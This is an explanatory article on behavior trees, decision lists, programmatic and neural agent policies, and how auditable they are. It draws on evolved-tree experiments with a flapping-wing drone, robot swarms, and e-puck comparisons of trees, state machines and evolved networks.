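# Evolved behavior trees and neural policies as auditable representations for agents

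## What behavior trees, decision lists and neural policies are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include delivery robots, video game characters and programs that defend computer networks. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from its observations. Many of the strongest learned policies are neural networks, whose behavior depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a set of instructions. Other policies, such as trees of tests or short programs, can be followed on paper. Engineers like these because they can check and repair them by hand. Researchers in robotics, games and cyber defense have compared the two kinds for years, partly to learn how much performance is lost by making a policy readable, and partly to learn whether reading a policy is a workable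 way to oversee an agent.

### Five ways to write a policy

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, supplies the standard formal account. At each time step the agent observes a state *s*, its policy π picks an action *a*, and the environment returns a reward *r* and a new state. Some policies assign one action to each state. Others assign a probability to every action, and the agent draws from those. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

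J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The search always runs inside some class of policies, and *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) distinguishes neural from programmatic policies by how that class is defined. The neural class contains every possible setting of the weights in a fixed network architecture, while the programmatic class contains every program that the grammar of a small, fixed language allows.

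A decision tree has a test at each inner node and an answer at each leaf. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) defines it for yes-or-no variables, whose values determine a single path from the root to a leaf. For an agent, the answer at that leaf is an action.

The same paper introduced the decision list, a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ). Each f is a condition, which may join several simple tests with "and", and the last f is always true. The output is the v paired with the first f that holds. Rivest suggested reading such a list as a general pattern whose exceptions come first. A list has a simpler structure than a decision tree because no further tests follow once a rule applies, but its individual rules can be more complex. He proved that lists whose rules join at most *k* tests can express every function that a decision tree of depth *k* can, as well as some that it can't.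 Nils Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs, introduced in 1994, use a similar idea in robotics. The agent continually scans a ranked list of condition-action rules and carries out the first whose condition holds.

A programmatic policy is a program in a language that someone designed for the task, with the agent's sensor readings and actions as its vocabulary. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the framework of programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning to Verma, Murali and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018. The languages can be tiny. In the one that Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, use, a program is either an action or a statement of the form "if B then A else E", where A is an action, E is again a program, and B tests whether a weighted sum of sensor readings is above zero. Unrolled, that is a decision list with arithmetic in its conditions.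 Their program for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, fits on one line:

```
if (-0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity
    - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0): Left else Right
```

It earns the maximum score of 500. A reader can see roughly why, because when the pole leans right, the angle term brings the sum below zero and the cart moves right, back under the pole. But to predict what the cart will do in a particular state, the reader still has to calculate the sum.

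A neural policy passes the observation through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer gives each action a score or a probability.

Behavior trees, the remaining form, need a longer account, because a diagram of one means little without the procedure that runs it.

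### How a behavior tree runs

Behavior trees originated in the video game industry, and roboticists later adopted them. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, explain their appeal by comparing them with the older finite state machine, in which each state has its own conditions for jumping to other states. If any of *n* states may follow any other, the designer has to maintain *n*(*n* − 1) transitions, or 90 for ten states. Deleting one state means revising every transition that led to it. A branch of a behavior tree returns a result to its parent instead of jumping to another branch, much as a function returns to the code that called it. The parent then determines what runs next.

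The root sends a signal, called a tick, at a regular frequency. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately returns Success if it has achieved its goal, Failure if it cannot, or Running if it needs more time. The leaves are conditions and actions. A condition checks a fact and returns only Success or Failure. An action sends commands to the robot or game character and may return any of the three values.

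Inner nodes route ticks to their children. A sequence ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running, passing that value up; it returns Success only if all its children do. A fallback node, which game developers usually call a selector, stops at the first child that returns Success or Running and returns Failure only if every child fails. A sequence is therefore used for steps that must all succeed, and a fallback for alternatives to try in order. The textbook also describes a parallel node, which ticks all its children and succeeds when a set number of them succeed, and decorators, which alter the result of a single child, for instance by swapping Success and Failure.

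Each tick starts at the root, so the tree rechecks its high-priority conditions many times a second and can interrupt an action halfway. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024) specifies that when a child of a "reactive" fallback node returns Success or Running, the node halts any active children to that child's right.

### A patrol robot in three notations

Take a robot with two inputs, *battery low* and *obstacle ahead*, and three actions, *charge*, *turn* and *patrol*. Its behavior tree could look like this, with the leftmost child of each node at the top:

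```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Battery low?
│   └── Charge
├── Sequence
│   ├── Obstacle ahead?
│   └── Turn
└── Patrol
```

Suppose the battery is full and there is a wall ahead. On the first tick, the root ticks the charging sequence. *Battery low?* returns Failure, so the sequence does too. The root then ticks the turning sequence. *Obstacle ahead?* returns Success, so the sequence ticks *Turn*, which starts the wheels and returns Running. The sequence also returns Running, so the root stops there and does not tick *Patrol*.

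Before the second tick, the battery drops below its threshold while the robot is still turning. On that tick, the root starts again from the beginning. *Battery low?* now returns Success, so *Charge* is ticked and returns Running. The root goes no further and halts *Turn*, and the robot heads for its dock.

As a decision list, the policy takes three rules:

1. If the battery is low, charge.
2. Otherwise, if there is an obstacle ahead, turn.
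3. Otherwise, patrol.

The list behaves like the tree as long as no action returns Failure. If another robot occupies the dock and *Charge* fails, the tree goes on to its next branch, and the robot may end up patrolling on a low battery. The list has no return values, so it keeps selecting *Charge*. For the same reason, Colledanchise and Ögren's translation of decision trees into behavior trees works only if every action always returns Running.

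A neural network could also do the job. It would have two inputs, each 1 or 0, two hidden layers of 16 units, and three outputs that each score one action. The robot would take the action with the highest score. This 2-16-16-3 network has 371 parameters: 48 in the first hidden layer (2 × 16 weights and 16 biases), 272 in the second (16 × 16 weights and 16 biases), and 51 in the output layer (16 × 3 weights and 3 biases).

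The robot example is slightly unfair to networks, because a network without hidden layers would need only nine parameters instead of 371, and six of them would be zero. It would score *charge* at 3 when the battery is low, *turn* at 2 when there is an obstacle, and *patrol* always at 1, which is about as readable as the list of three rules. An inspector could even run the larger network on all four combinations of the two yes-or-no inputs and write down what it does. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. One platform-game benchmark in the behavior tree textbook has 52 yes-or-no conditions, or up to 4.5 quadrillion combinations, and most robots have sensors that return continuous values.

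### Genetic programming

People wrote the first behavior trees by hand. Genetic programming lets a computer search for them by imitating breeding. The program starts with a population of random trees built from conditions and actions the designer supplies. It runs each tree, usually in simulation, and gives it a score called its fitness. For the patrol robot, fitness might increase with distance covered and decrease with each collision and each flat battery. Trees with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. In tournament selection, for example, the program draws a few trees at random and keeps the best of them, so a middling tree is sometimes chosen.

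Crossover combines two parents by putting a branch from one into the other. For example, parent A might charge when the battery is low and otherwise patrol, so it drives into walls. Parent B might turn at obstacles and otherwise patrol, so its battery runs out. If crossover replaces A's *Patrol* leaf with a copy of all of B, the child charges when the battery is low, turns at obstacles and otherwise patrols. The child has nine nodes and the handwritten tree has eight, but they behave the same. Most crossovers don't turn out nearly this well. Mutation makes random changes to a single tree. Colledanchise and Ögren describe small mutations, which alter a parameter in a leaf, and large ones, which replace a whole branch with a new random one. Scoring and breeding repeat each generation until a tree is good enough or time runs out.

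How well this works depends a good deal on how the designer narrows the search. The agent in the 52-condition benchmark had only five actions, and Colledanchise and Ögren found that plain genetic programming often built trees that checked many conditions and did almost nothing. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) notes that constraints on the trees usually make the search feasible, but the result may not carry over to some tasks. It also cites several studies in which evolved trees outperformed manual designs.

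Evolved programs are hard to read mainly because of bloat, the growth of programs without a matching gain in fitness. For example, mutation might insert a new branch, "if the battery is low, turn", just after the patrol robot's charging branch. As long as *Charge* never fails, the new branch never acts. It doesn't change the score, so there is no selection pressure to remove it, and such branches, called introns, accumulate over many generations. According to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), early studies established that introns make up most of the material in evolved programs, though many researchers believe that they help the search by preserving material that can be used later. *EvoSpeak* (2025) describes evolved trees as interpretable in principle, but in practice often so large and deeply nested that people struggle to follow them.

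The usual remedy is to penalize size. The search ranks each tree by f − c·ℓ, where f is its raw fitness, ℓ its number of nodes and c a constant that the designer picks. If the eight-node patrol tree and an eleven-node version with the idle branch both have a raw fitness of 0.90, then with c = 0.01 they score 0.82 and 0.79, and the shorter tree ranks higher. With c = 0.1, however, the eight-node tree scores only 0.10, while a tree with the single leaf *Patrol* and a raw fitness of, say, 0.50 scores 0.40 and takes over the population. More generally, *EvoSpeak* notes that strong size control can reduce diversity and discard useful building blocks too early.

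Another option is to prune the tree afterwards. Colledanchise and Ögren remove one branch at a time, run the trimmed tree again, and restore the branch only if the reward falls. This produces short, readable trees, but it can remove branches that are needed only in situations the trials didn't include. If the dock was always free in simulation, pruning would delete the idle branch above, which acts when *Charge* fails.

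### The form of a policy and the search behind it

Behavior trees are commonly evolved and neural networks commonly trained by gradient, meaning by many small weight changes in the direction that improves the score, but neither pairing is necessary. Neuroevolution produces networks by mutation and selection, and *Task-Specific Activation Functions for Neuroevolution using Grammatical Evolution* (2025) extends the evolution to the nonlinear functions inside the units. A behavior tree with a fixed, handwritten structure can still learn. Colledanchise and Ögren recount an experiment in which an agent moved through burning rooms under a handwritten tree while a single leaf learned by trial and error which of three extinguishers worked on which type of fire, and the leaf's accuracy converged to 100%.

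Programs can even learn by gradient, as Hu and colleagues show. A gradient needs smooth changes and an if-statement jumps, so during training they replace the jump with a slope. Where the finished program would take a branch whenever a weighted sum φ(s) is above zero, the training version takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−φ(s))). Training also keeps every program shape up to a maximum depth in play at once, each with its own probability, and the agent acts on the weighted average of them all:

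π(a | s) = Σ P(ζ) · π_ζ(a | s)

Here ζ runs over the possible programs, P(ζ) is the weight of each, and π_ζ(a | s) is what that program contributes to the probability of action *a*.

A weighted average of programs cannot be read as a single program, so an earlier method, π-PRL, kept the most probable program halfway through training and deleted the rest. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the score collapsed then and did not recover, although the remaining program trained for the whole second half. Hu and colleagues instead penalize the entropy H of the weights, which measures how widely they are spread over different programs, so that one program gradually gets nearly all the weight. They prove that extracting this program then discards at most 1 − e^(−H) of the total weight, which is under 10% when H is 0.1. They do not aim for zero entropy, because that can lock training into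 a poor program too early.

A study that compares an evolved behavior tree with a gradient-trained network changes both the representation and the search method, so if the tree performs better, either change may be the cause.

### What an auditor needs from a policy

An auditor who has to approve a policy before an agent runs on it may want to predict a single decision, understand the policy as a whole, prove that some property always holds, edit the policy, and confirm that what they are inspecting is what will actually run. People tend to use the word "interpretable" as if a policy that allows one of these allows all of them.

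The distinction between understanding one decision and understanding the whole policy goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. He noted that this could mean that the whole model is small or that a single prediction takes little computation, and that a model's size can grow much faster than the computation per prediction. A full decision tree of depth 20 needs only 20 tests per decision, which a person can do by hand, but it has over a million leaves, too many to read through. The 371-parameter network needs 336 multiplications per decision, which would be tedious by hand, but all its parameters fit on a page. Lipton concluded that no model family is inherently interpretable, and that very deep trees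 and unwieldy rule lists could be less transparent than a compact network.

Lipton is right about size, but grasping a policy also depends on other properties. He lists one of them separately as decomposability, which a model has when each of its parts makes sense on its own. The condition *Battery low?* makes sense on its own, unlike most weights between two hidden units. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures the two senses of simulatability by rewriting every policy as plain step-by-step code, then recording its size in bytes and the seconds it takes to produce one action. These convenient proxies let researchers compare thousands of policies without human subjects, but a byte count doesn't depend on whether the names in the code mean anything to the reader.

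Behavior trees can also hide complexity in their leaves. In their Pac-Man example, Colledanchise and Ögren recommend putting the hard spatial reasoning, such as how to avoid dead ends, inside the action *Avoid Ghosts*. The tree stays small, but the leaf that holds this reasoning might be a page of ordinary code or a neural network.

Proving a property of a behavior tree can also require checking the code inside its leaves. In the patrol robot's decision list, the first rule catches every low-battery case, so an auditor can see at a glance that the robot never patrols on a low battery. To prove the same for the behavior tree, the auditor must also show that the code inside the *Charge* leaf never returns Failure. Formal tools can help with larger cases. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022) expresses behavior trees in Event-B, a mathematical language in which engineers describe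 a system and prove that it stays within stated limits.

The clearest advantage of readable forms is that they are easier to edit. To make the robot stop for people, an engineer adds one rule at the top of the list or one branch at the left of the tree. With the network, the engineer would have to retrain it and then retest everything it did before. The advantage shrinks as a list grows, because each rule applies only when none of the rules above it do. Colledanchise and Ögren warn that adding or removing rules in a long teleo-reactive program is likely to cause errors.

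The last need, that the audited object is the one that runs, gets the least attention. It fails if the auditor reads the program that came out of a blend while the agent runs the blend. It can fail when the auditor reads a simple student policy that imitates a network while the network stays in control. It can even fail when the auditor reads the right tree. Some behavior tree libraries offer fallback nodes with memory, which do not recheck a child that has already failed until the whole node finishes. In the textbook's notation, only an asterisk distinguishes them from ordinary fallback nodes. If the patrol robot's tree has such a node at its root and the robot starts with a full battery and a clear path, both conditions fail once, *Patrol* returns Running, and from then on the robot checks neither its battery nor the way ahead.

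## Evolved trees that people read and repaired: a small drone and foraging robots

*Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* (Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues, 2014) reports an early test, at Delft University of Technology, of whether people can repair an evolved tree. The researchers evolved a behavior tree in simulation for a 20-gram drone. The tree failed on the real drone, and they used what they could read in it to get it working. They describe this as the first use of an evolved behavior tree on a physical robot.

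### The DelFly and its window

The drone, the DelFly Explorer, flies by flapping wings that span 28 centimeters. It carries two tiny cameras, and onboard software compares their images to estimate depth. The drone started at a random position in a closed square room and had to find an open window 80 centimeters wide and fly through it. The tree only steered left and right. In the real flights, a person controlled the drone's height remotely.

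The tree's inputs were four numbers that vision software computed from each pair of images: the window's position in the picture, the window detector's response (lower meant more certain), the total disparity, and the difference in disparity between left and right. Disparity is how far an object shifts between the two cameras' images, so a high total means that something is close. Each condition in the tree tested whether one of these numbers was above or below a threshold. The only action set the rudder and always returned Success. Sequences and fallbacks joined these leaves, and the tree had no Running value and no memory.

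Evolution began with 100 random trees and ran for 150 generations, with six simulated flights per tree in each generation. A flight through the window scored 1. Any other flight scored

F = 1 / (1 + 3d)

where d is the final distance from the window's center, so a drone that ended one meter away scored 0.25. Crossover produced 80% of each new generation, and the four best trees survived unchanged. Parents came from tournaments of six trees, which the fittest won unless the runner-up was smaller. Each starting position stayed in use until the four best trees all succeeded from it. When Scheper and colleagues had changed the positions every generation, they could not tell a better tree from an easier start.

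The average tree grew from about 5,000 nodes to 7,000 early on, then shrank to about 1,000 by generation 50 and to under 150 by the end. The best final tree had 32 nodes, and pruning those that had no effect left 8, which are easy to describe. When nothing is close by, the drone turns slightly right. When the total disparity is high, it turns right as sharply as it can. When the detector finds a window, it turns moderately left. The tree doesn't use the window's position in the image, so the drone sometimes drifted off course, lost sight of the window and hit the wall.

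For comparison, Scheper and colleagues wrote a tree by hand, with 22 nodes according to their text and 26 according to their table of results. Over 250 simulated flights, the evolved tree succeeded in 88% and the handwritten one in 82%. The handwritten tree could turn away from a wall in either direction, which sometimes trapped the drone in a corner. The researchers knew of ways to fix this but left the flaw in as an error typical of human design. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a careful engineer's tree would perform. The evolved tree was also slower, at 40 seconds per flight against 32, and passed closer to the window's edge. The fitness function rewarded neither speed nor flying through the middle of the window.

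### Repairing the tree in flight

Neither tree got the real drone through the window at first. The simulator modeled an older DelFly with a different steering mechanism. The real drone could turn in a radius of 0.5 meters instead of 1.25, responded to commands in under a second instead of 2.2 seconds, and steered unevenly to the left and right. There were also drafts around the window. Roboticists call such differences between simulation and the physical world the reality gap.

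The team first adjusted only the last part of the flight, the approach to the window. That didn't work, because the way the drone avoided walls determined where its approach began and at what angle. They then stopped tuning for success directly. Instead, they split each tree into its sub-behaviors and adjusted each one until it looked the way it had in simulation. For the evolved tree, this took three steps:

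1. **Window detection.** The tree turned left when the detector's response fell below 69. Flying the drone around the room showed that the real response never got that low, so this branch never acted. The team raised the threshold until the window triggered it but other parts of the room were unlikely to.
2. **Wall avoidance.** In the simulated room, which was 8 meters wide, the hard right turn began about 4 meters from the wall. The real room was 5 meters wide, so the team changed the disparity threshold to make the turn begin at about 2.5 meters.
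3. **Turning.** The real drone turned too tightly, so they scaled its turn commands until the radius matched the simulated one.

Tuning the evolved tree took about three flights of three minutes each. The handwritten tree, which had about three times as many nodes, took eight. Each repaired tree then made 26 test flights. The evolved tree succeeded in 14 (54%) and the handwritten tree in 12 (46%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The handwritten tree got caught in corners four times and the evolved tree never did, as the simulations had suggested. This is better evidence than the success rates that the repair had reproduced the simulated behavior. But both success rates were more than 30 percentage points lower than in simulation.

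Reading the tree helped because each threshold belonged to one recognizable part of the flight and referred to something people could measure in the room. It also exposed a weakness in how the tree lined the drone up with the window, which was by keeping it four meters from the wall, the middle of an 8-meter room. Scheper and colleagues pointed out that this would work less well if the window were off center or the room a different size. Much of the tree's readability came from its four inputs, which engineers had chosen to be meaningful. A tree with thresholds on single pixels would have the same form but would be hopeless to tune by hand.

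All three repairs also recalibrated an input or an output. An engineer could do the same with a neural network without reading its weights, but the tree showed which quantities to recalibrate and, for the window detector, which value the response had to reach. Scheper and colleagues didn't fly a neural controller, so their experiment doesn't measure how much time this saved.

### Foraging with 25 small robots

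In *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics* (2018), Jones, Studley and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory evolved a tree for kilobots, cheap robots that move by vibrating and exchange infrared messages over about 10 centimeters. Twenty-five kilobots, all running the same tree, started in a circular nest marked by projected light and surrounded by a food region. A robot picked up food by entering that region and delivered it by returning to the nest.

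The team ran the evolution 25 times, each with 25 trees over 200 generations, for a total of 1.1 million simulations. Fitness was the food delivered as a share of what the robots could deliver by shuttling along the shortest route. Because a kilobot has only 2 kilobytes of working memory, trees that used too much of it received lower fitness scores, which also kept the trees short. The best tree scored 0.075 in simulation and, without any repair, 0.058 on the real robots, a drop of 23%.

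Jones and colleagues simplified this tree by hand from 24 lines to 18 and explained it in three parts. A robot drives forward until it reaches food. It then alternates left turns and forward movement until it leaves the food region, then drives forward again and probably reaches the nest. If it re-enters the food while it is still turning, the third part adds more left turns.

The third part contains a condition that holds only if the distance to the nest falls by more than 59 millimeters in half a second. Jones and colleagues conclude that it always fails, because a kilobot can't move that fast. This may be wrong, because the input is an estimate based on neighbors' messages and averaged over five readings. When a robot outside the marked regions receives no message, the reading defaults to 500 millimeters. If a neighbor then comes into range and the next reading is 200 millimeters, the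 average drops by 60 although the robot has hardly moved. So even to understand 18 lines, a reader has to know how each input is calculated.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit, which is that nobody can currently predict the swarm's behavior from the controller alone, because it depends on how the robots interact with each other and their surroundings.

### Evolution on board the robots

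*Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (Jones, Winfield and colleagues, 2019) moved the evolution onto the robots. Nine wheeled robots with graphics processors had to push a blue frisbee toward one end of a small arena. Each robot kept its own population of 256 trees, tested them in simulations of the whole swarm, and sent its best tree to the others. Every two minutes, it switched to the best tree it had. A handwritten collision-avoidance branch, placed to the left of the evolved part, always ran first. People can add such a branch without understanding the evolved part.

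Each run lasted 16 minutes, enough for 84 generations on average. A fitness of 1 would mean that the frisbee moved in the right direction at the robots' top speed. Over 20 runs, the final fitness averaged 0.21 in simulation but 0.085 for the real swarm during the last two minutes, with single runs between −0.20 and 0.24. The doctoral thesis behind this work, *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms* (Jones, 2020), lists 29 runs, nine of which Jones excluded because robots had failed or communication was slow.

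Jones and colleagues tested each of the 20 runs separately and found a significant difference between simulation and reality in only two. Because each run had only one real measurement, this test could easily miss a shortfall that many runs share. When Jones simulated each run's final mixture of trees again, the scores averaged about 0.14, still well above 0.085.

In the run with the highest simulated fitness, a single tree of 134 nodes came to control seven of the nine robots. Simplification reduced it to nine nodes. If the frisbee is not straight ahead, the robot circles counterclockwise until it sees blue, then steers toward it. If the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot drives forward when it is facing the target end of the arena, and turns on the spot and stops when it is facing the other way. The frisbee therefore tends to move only toward the target end.

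One robot's behavior is easier to understand from the nine nodes than the swarm's. Jones and colleagues learned how the robots affected each other by running simulations. A lone robot could end up pushing the frisbee in circles, while two robots corrected each other's course. Adding robots improved performance more than proportionally, up to a swarm size of seven. Jones and colleagues then changed four numbers in the tree by hand so that a lone robot would push more steadily. Its fitness rose from 0.039 to 0.12 and the whole swarm's from 0.27 to 0.30, though these gains were measured only in simulation. According to the thesis, adding robots no longer improved performance more than proportionally with the edited tree.

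The other two robots ran a tree that relied on a quirk in the software. Nodes were supposed to set the movement command only once per tick, and the software marked an unset command with the special value "not a number". One node in the evolved tree used this value in a calculation, which again gave "not a number". The command therefore still looked unset, and a later node could set it. An auditor who knew the official rules for behavior trees but not this detail would have predicted the wrong movements. Jones found the quirk by working through the tree line by line.

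### How much of an evolved tree does nothing

Simplification removed most of nearly every tree in these experiments.

| Tree | As evolved | Simplified | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelFly (Scheper and colleagues) | 32 nodes | 8 | 75% |
| Kilobot foraging (Jones and colleagues) | 24 lines | 18 | 25% |
| Frisbee, on seven robots (Jones) | 134 nodes | 20 by automatic rules, then 9 by hand | 85%, then 93% |
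| Frisbee, on two robots (Jones) | 235 nodes | 36 by automatic rules, then 13 by hand | 85%, then 94% |
| Seven frisbee trees from another run (Jones) | 56 to 112 nodes | 13 to 46 by automatic rules | 60% to 82% |

For example, the automatic rules delete nodes that can never run because a sibling to their left always fails in a sequence or always succeeds in a fallback. Unlike pruning by trial, these rules preserve the tree's behavior in every situation. To catch programming errors, Jones also ran the original and reduced trees on nine simulated robots for 60 seconds and checked that the two logs were identical.

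Reducing the tree from 20 nodes to 9 took more thought. One branch, for example, only changed a temporary variable that another branch always overwrote before anything used it. To see this, Jones had to follow the data through the tree as well as the order in which its nodes ran.

These percentages come from a few successful trees, and all three projects favored small trees during evolution or penalized large ones. With weaker pressure on size, the share of useless code could well be higher.

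### Small trees that explain little

Later work evolved trees in several layers or in large collections, and some of it shows that a short tree can still mislead its reader. In *A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control*, Montague, Hart and Paechter first evolved trees for six simple skills, such as "go to food" and "reduce density" (spreading out), then evolved a top-level tree that used these skills as its actions. On a simulated foraging task with nine robots, this worked significantly better than evolving one tree from basic movements. Giving the top-level tree eight versions of each skill produced higher median scores than giving it one.

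Montague and colleagues pruned one of the best top-level trees by hand and described it in words. A robot that is carrying food first moves away from the food region, as one would expect. But if it isn't in the nest yet, it then runs "go to food". They suspect that this skill only moved the robot forward or backward, since the fitness function didn't require the top-level tree to use a skill for its original purpose. A reader who trusted the label would misunderstand the policy. To find out what the robot does, the reader would have to read the evolved tree inside that leaf.

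*A Quality-Diversity Approach to Evolving a Repertoire of Diverse Behaviour-Trees*, an earlier study by Montague, Hart and colleagues, evolved a collection of the skills themselves. It used MAP-Elites, a method that sorts trees into a grid by behavior and keeps the best few in each cell. The grid had three axes, including the ratio of forward to backward movement. For each of three skills, a single run produced about 300 different trees, and the best were at least as good as those from ordinary genetic programming. The study calls the trees human-readable but did not test this. A single tree may well be readable, but reading all of the roughly 900 would take much more work.

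*Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution With PPA-style Behavior Trees* (Neupane and Goodrich, 2022) uses grammatical evolution, in which crossover and mutation act on strings of bits and a grammar translates each string into a valid tree. Its grammar builds trees from small units that first check whether a goal has already been met and, if not, whether the conditions for an action hold. In simulation, 100 agents each evolved their own tree while they worked, and copied bit strings from agents they met. They succeeded in 75% of 64 runs on foraging and on clearing debris from a nest, compared with 9.3% for an earlier system.

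The agents succeeded only while evolution was running. A swarm of 100 copies of the fittest tree failed at both tasks. Foraging needs at least four of the small units, one each to find the food, pick it up, carry it home and drop it, but 97.8% of the 3,235 different trees that evolved had only one unit. The agents had succeeded by switching trees as their situation changed. An inspector could understand any one of these trees in a minute without learning how the swarm gathers food, and the agent might be running a different tree by then.

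### The missing comparison with networks

None of these studies ran a neural controller under the same conditions as its evolved trees. Scheper and colleagues compared their evolved tree with a handwritten one, and Jones and colleagues compared one of theirs with a simple tree that drives forward and avoids collisions. Neupane and Goodrich, as well as both Montague studies, compared evolved trees with other evolved trees. Montague and colleagues suggest replacing their top-level tree with a network to measure how much performance they lose by using a readable tree, but leave this to future work. In his thesis, Jones argues that a behavior tree will always be easier to analyze than a network of similar complexity because a tree can be split into parts, but he did not test this on readers.

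The experiments show that people can understand and adjust some evolved trees. In the DelFly's case, their adjustments turned a controller that failed into one that worked about half the time. The people who made the adjustments had also built the robots, chosen the inputs and written the software, so an outside auditor would probably find it harder. The experiments didn't include a network for comparison, so they can't show whether the trees performed better, lost less performance in the move to reality or took less work to repair. There is some evidence on the move to reality, since Montague and colleagues note that behavior trees transferred more successfully than evolved networks on e-puck robots.

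## Robot swarms in simulation and in reality: trees, state machines and evolved networks

In *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020) ran behavior trees and neural networks on the same physical robots, which none of the studies of evolved trees above did. Three automatic design methods produced controllers for a swarm of 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7 centimeters across. Maple builds behavior trees, Chocolate builds probabilistic state machines, and EvoStick evolves neural networks. In one of the two missions, the networks did best in simulation and worst in reality.

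### Three methods and two missions

An e-puck can sense obstacles, light, the color of the floor (black, gray or white), and the number and direction of other robots within 70 centimeters. EvoStick connects these readings to the wheels through a network with 24 inputs, 2 outputs and no hidden layer. Evolution sets the network's 50 weights, 24 for each wheel plus a constant for each, compared with 371 parameters in the patrol robot's network.

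Maple and Chocolate combine 12 modules that people wrote in advance, rather than setting wheel speeds directly. Six are behaviors: explore at random, stop, approach the light, move away from the light, approach other robots, and move away from other robots. The other six are conditions: black floor, gray floor, white floor, many neighbors, few neighbors, and a random draw. Some modules have adjustable parameters, such as the probability that *Black floor?* holds when the floor is black. In a Chocolate state machine, each state is a behavior and each transition to another state has a condition. There are up to four states, with up to four transitions out of each. Maple arranges the same modules in a tree with at most four behaviors.

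The search methods differ too. In each generation, EvoStick tests 100 networks ten times each, keeps the best 20 and fills the other 80 places with mutated copies of them. Maple and Chocolate use a racing algorithm, Iterated F-race, which draws candidate controllers at random and tests them on the same series of starting positions. It drops a candidate as soon as a statistical test shows it is significantly worse than another, which saves simulation runs for the rest. For the next race, it draws new candidates, favoring those that resemble the survivors.

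Each design process had a budget of 50,000 simulation runs, enough for 50 generations of EvoStick. Ligot and colleagues ran every method 10 times per mission and tested each resulting controller once in simulation and once on the robots.

Both missions took place in a twelve-sided arena of about 5 square meters and lasted 120 seconds. In foraging, a robot picked up an imaginary item by entering one of two black circles and delivered it by reaching a white nest with a lamp behind it. The score was the number of items delivered. In aggregation, the robots had to gather on one of two black circles, and the score at the end was

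F = max(N_left, N_right) / N

where N is the size of the swarm. If 5 robots stood on the left circle and 13 on the right, the score was 13/20, or 0.65.

### The reversal on real robots

In the aggregation simulations, EvoStick scored significantly higher than Maple and Chocolate, which scored about the same. On the real robots, Maple and Chocolate both scored significantly higher than EvoStick. In simulation, EvoStick's networks steered robots along the edge of the arena and then toward others that already stood on a black circle. Real robots running these networks tended to stay near the walls, had more trouble finding the circles, and soon left them. The trees and state machines used a simpler strategy of searching the arena and stopping on black, but no method got the real robots to gather on the same circle.

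In foraging, all three methods scored about the same in simulation and significantly lower in reality. EvoStick's score dropped the most and ended significantly below the other two. Most of the trees and state machines made a robot explore until it found a black circle, then follow the light back to the nest. In simulation, the networks drove the robots in loops that passed through a food source and the nest. On the real robots, the loops were much smaller and the swarm bunched up near the light.

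The loops make sense because the network has no memory and so can't record whether the robot is carrying an item. A path that keeps crossing both places works without that record, but only if the loop is the right size, and a modest error in the wheel speeds can make it the wrong size. A robot that explores until it sees black doesn't need to drive as precisely.

### Bias, variance and prebuilt modules

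Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *AutoMoDe*, had already proposed an explanation, which they took from machine learning. The expected error of a model that learns from data splits into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains because the model is too restricted to match the truth. Variance measures how much the fitted model depends on the particular data it learned from. A flexible model has little bias, but it can fit chance patterns in its training data and then do badly on new data, which is called overfitting.

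For a robot controller, the simulator corresponds to the training data and reality to new data. A network can make fine adjustments to the wheels in response to every sensor reading, so evolution may find movements that work only because the simulator is slightly wrong. A method that can only combine prebuilt modules has fewer opportunities to exploit such errors, but it may be unable to express the best controller.

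Ligot and colleagues conclude that their results confirm this account. Maple and Chocolate share the same modules, and both lost less performance than EvoStick on real robots, so their robustness seems to come more from the modules than from the choice between a tree and a state machine. The DelFly's tree also suggests this, since it had no such modules and at first failed on the real drone.

The comparison of Maple with Chocolate is a clean one, but EvoStick differs from both in several respects at once:

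| | Maple | Chocolate | EvoStick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Behavior tree | State machine | Neural network |
| What the search adjusts | Choice, order and settings of modules | Choice, links and settings of modules | 50 weights |
| Search method | Iterated F-race | Iterated F-race | Evolution |
| Memory of the current activity | Yes | Yes | No |

The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, a problem that also affects later tests in racing games and grid worlds. The modules also contain human knowledge, such as how to avoid obstacles on the way to the light. They may transfer well because experts wrote them for this robot, rather than because there are few ways to combine them.

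*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) compared automatic methods with human designers on five other tasks. Like evolved controllers, handwritten ones performed worse on the real robots than in simulation, and the human designers too did better when they could only combine prebuilt modules.

### Why the trees did not beat the state machines

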